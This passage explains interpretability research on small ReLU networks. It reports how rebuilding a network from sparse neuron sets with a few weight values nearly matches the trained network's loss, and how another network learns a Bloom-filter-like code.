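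In a more demanding test, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rebuilt the network. They kept the list of which neurons belong to which feature and replaced all the weights with three numbers: one value for the large input weights, one for the small ones, and a scale for the pseudoinverse. The rebuilt network had 1.13 times the trained network's loss. Dropping half the features gives 28 times the trained network's loss, or 26 times with a constant offset for the dropped features, and a random network gives 56 times.

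They also replaced the learned sets with designed ones, each with five neurons. In the table, "even" means every neuron belongs to the same number of sets. To reduce overlaps, they repeatedly swapped two assignments and kept each swap that didn't increase the sum of squared overlaps.

| Neuron sets | Input weights | Read-off | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | two values | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.90 |
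| Even | two values | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.67 |
| Random, overlaps reduced | two values | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.36 |
| Even, overlaps reduced | two values | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
| Learned | two values | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Learned | fitted one by one | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
| Learned | two values | trained separately | 1.06 |
| Learned | as trained | as trained | 1.00 |

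The choice of sets hardly matters, as long as they are even and overlap little. Random sets do noticeably worse, as they do in the AND layer. With only 50 neurons, chance overlaps are large enough to matter, and training evidently reduced them.

The remaining 13% comes from the exact values of the weights, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim can only partly explain. Neurons that serve more features have smaller input weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation. But when the researchers fitted the weights for even sets, where every neuron serves the same number of features, the values varied almost as much.

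Restoring the inputs' random directions in 1,000 dimensions gave practically the same code. With 1,000 features, 500 neurons and an input vector of 500 dimensions, the error was again spread fairly evenly, with a ratio of 0.06. For 100 features in a vector of 50 dimensions, the ratio rose to 0.20. These last two tests measured only the spread of the errors, so the networks may have learned a different code.

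### A network that identifies the active inputs

A similar code appeared in a task with more Boolean outputs. Gibson (2026), in *neural networks learn bloom filters*, trained a one-layer ReLU network on inputs with a few active tokens from a large vocabulary, each with a random positive strength. The network had to assign equal probability to all the active tokens and zero to the rest, whatever their strengths. Its input weights again fell into two clearly separate ranges, so each token had a sparse set of positions.

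A Bloom filter is a data structure for recording which items are in a collection. Each item has a few fixed positions in a list of bits, and adding the item sets those bits to 1. A lookup checks whether all the item's bits are 1. It never misses an added item, but it wrongly reports an absent one as present if other items have set all its bits to 1.

In Gibson's explanation, the incoming vector adds up the strengths of the active tokens at each position, and the ReLU layer caps these sums at a common level. If a residual connection carries a sum $z$ forward and a neuron subtracts $\mathrm{ReLU}(z-t)$, the result is $\min(z,t)$. If every active token has a strength of at least $t$, each position that an active token uses then has the value $t$, and every other position has 0. Each position thus computes an OR over the tokens that use it. The read-off for a token adds up the values at its positions,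 and the sum reaches its maximum only if all of them are on, as in an AND with many inputs.

The trained network made the errors that this explanation predicts. When the active tokens together covered an absent token's whole set of positions, the absent token received about as much probability as the active ones. Absent tokens with one uncovered position received much smaller shares, all of similar size. Overlap between active tokens helps this network, because the tokens then cover fewer positions in total, which makes false matches less likely. In the fourth-power network, overlap between active features only causes errors.

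Gibson's account is also incomplete. Judging by the weights, the active tokens' scores should differ more than they do, so something in the network evens them out. Gibson does not claim that language models use Bloom filters. The network's task is only to identify which tokens are present, so its ORs and ANDs recover its inputs rather than compute new combinations of them.
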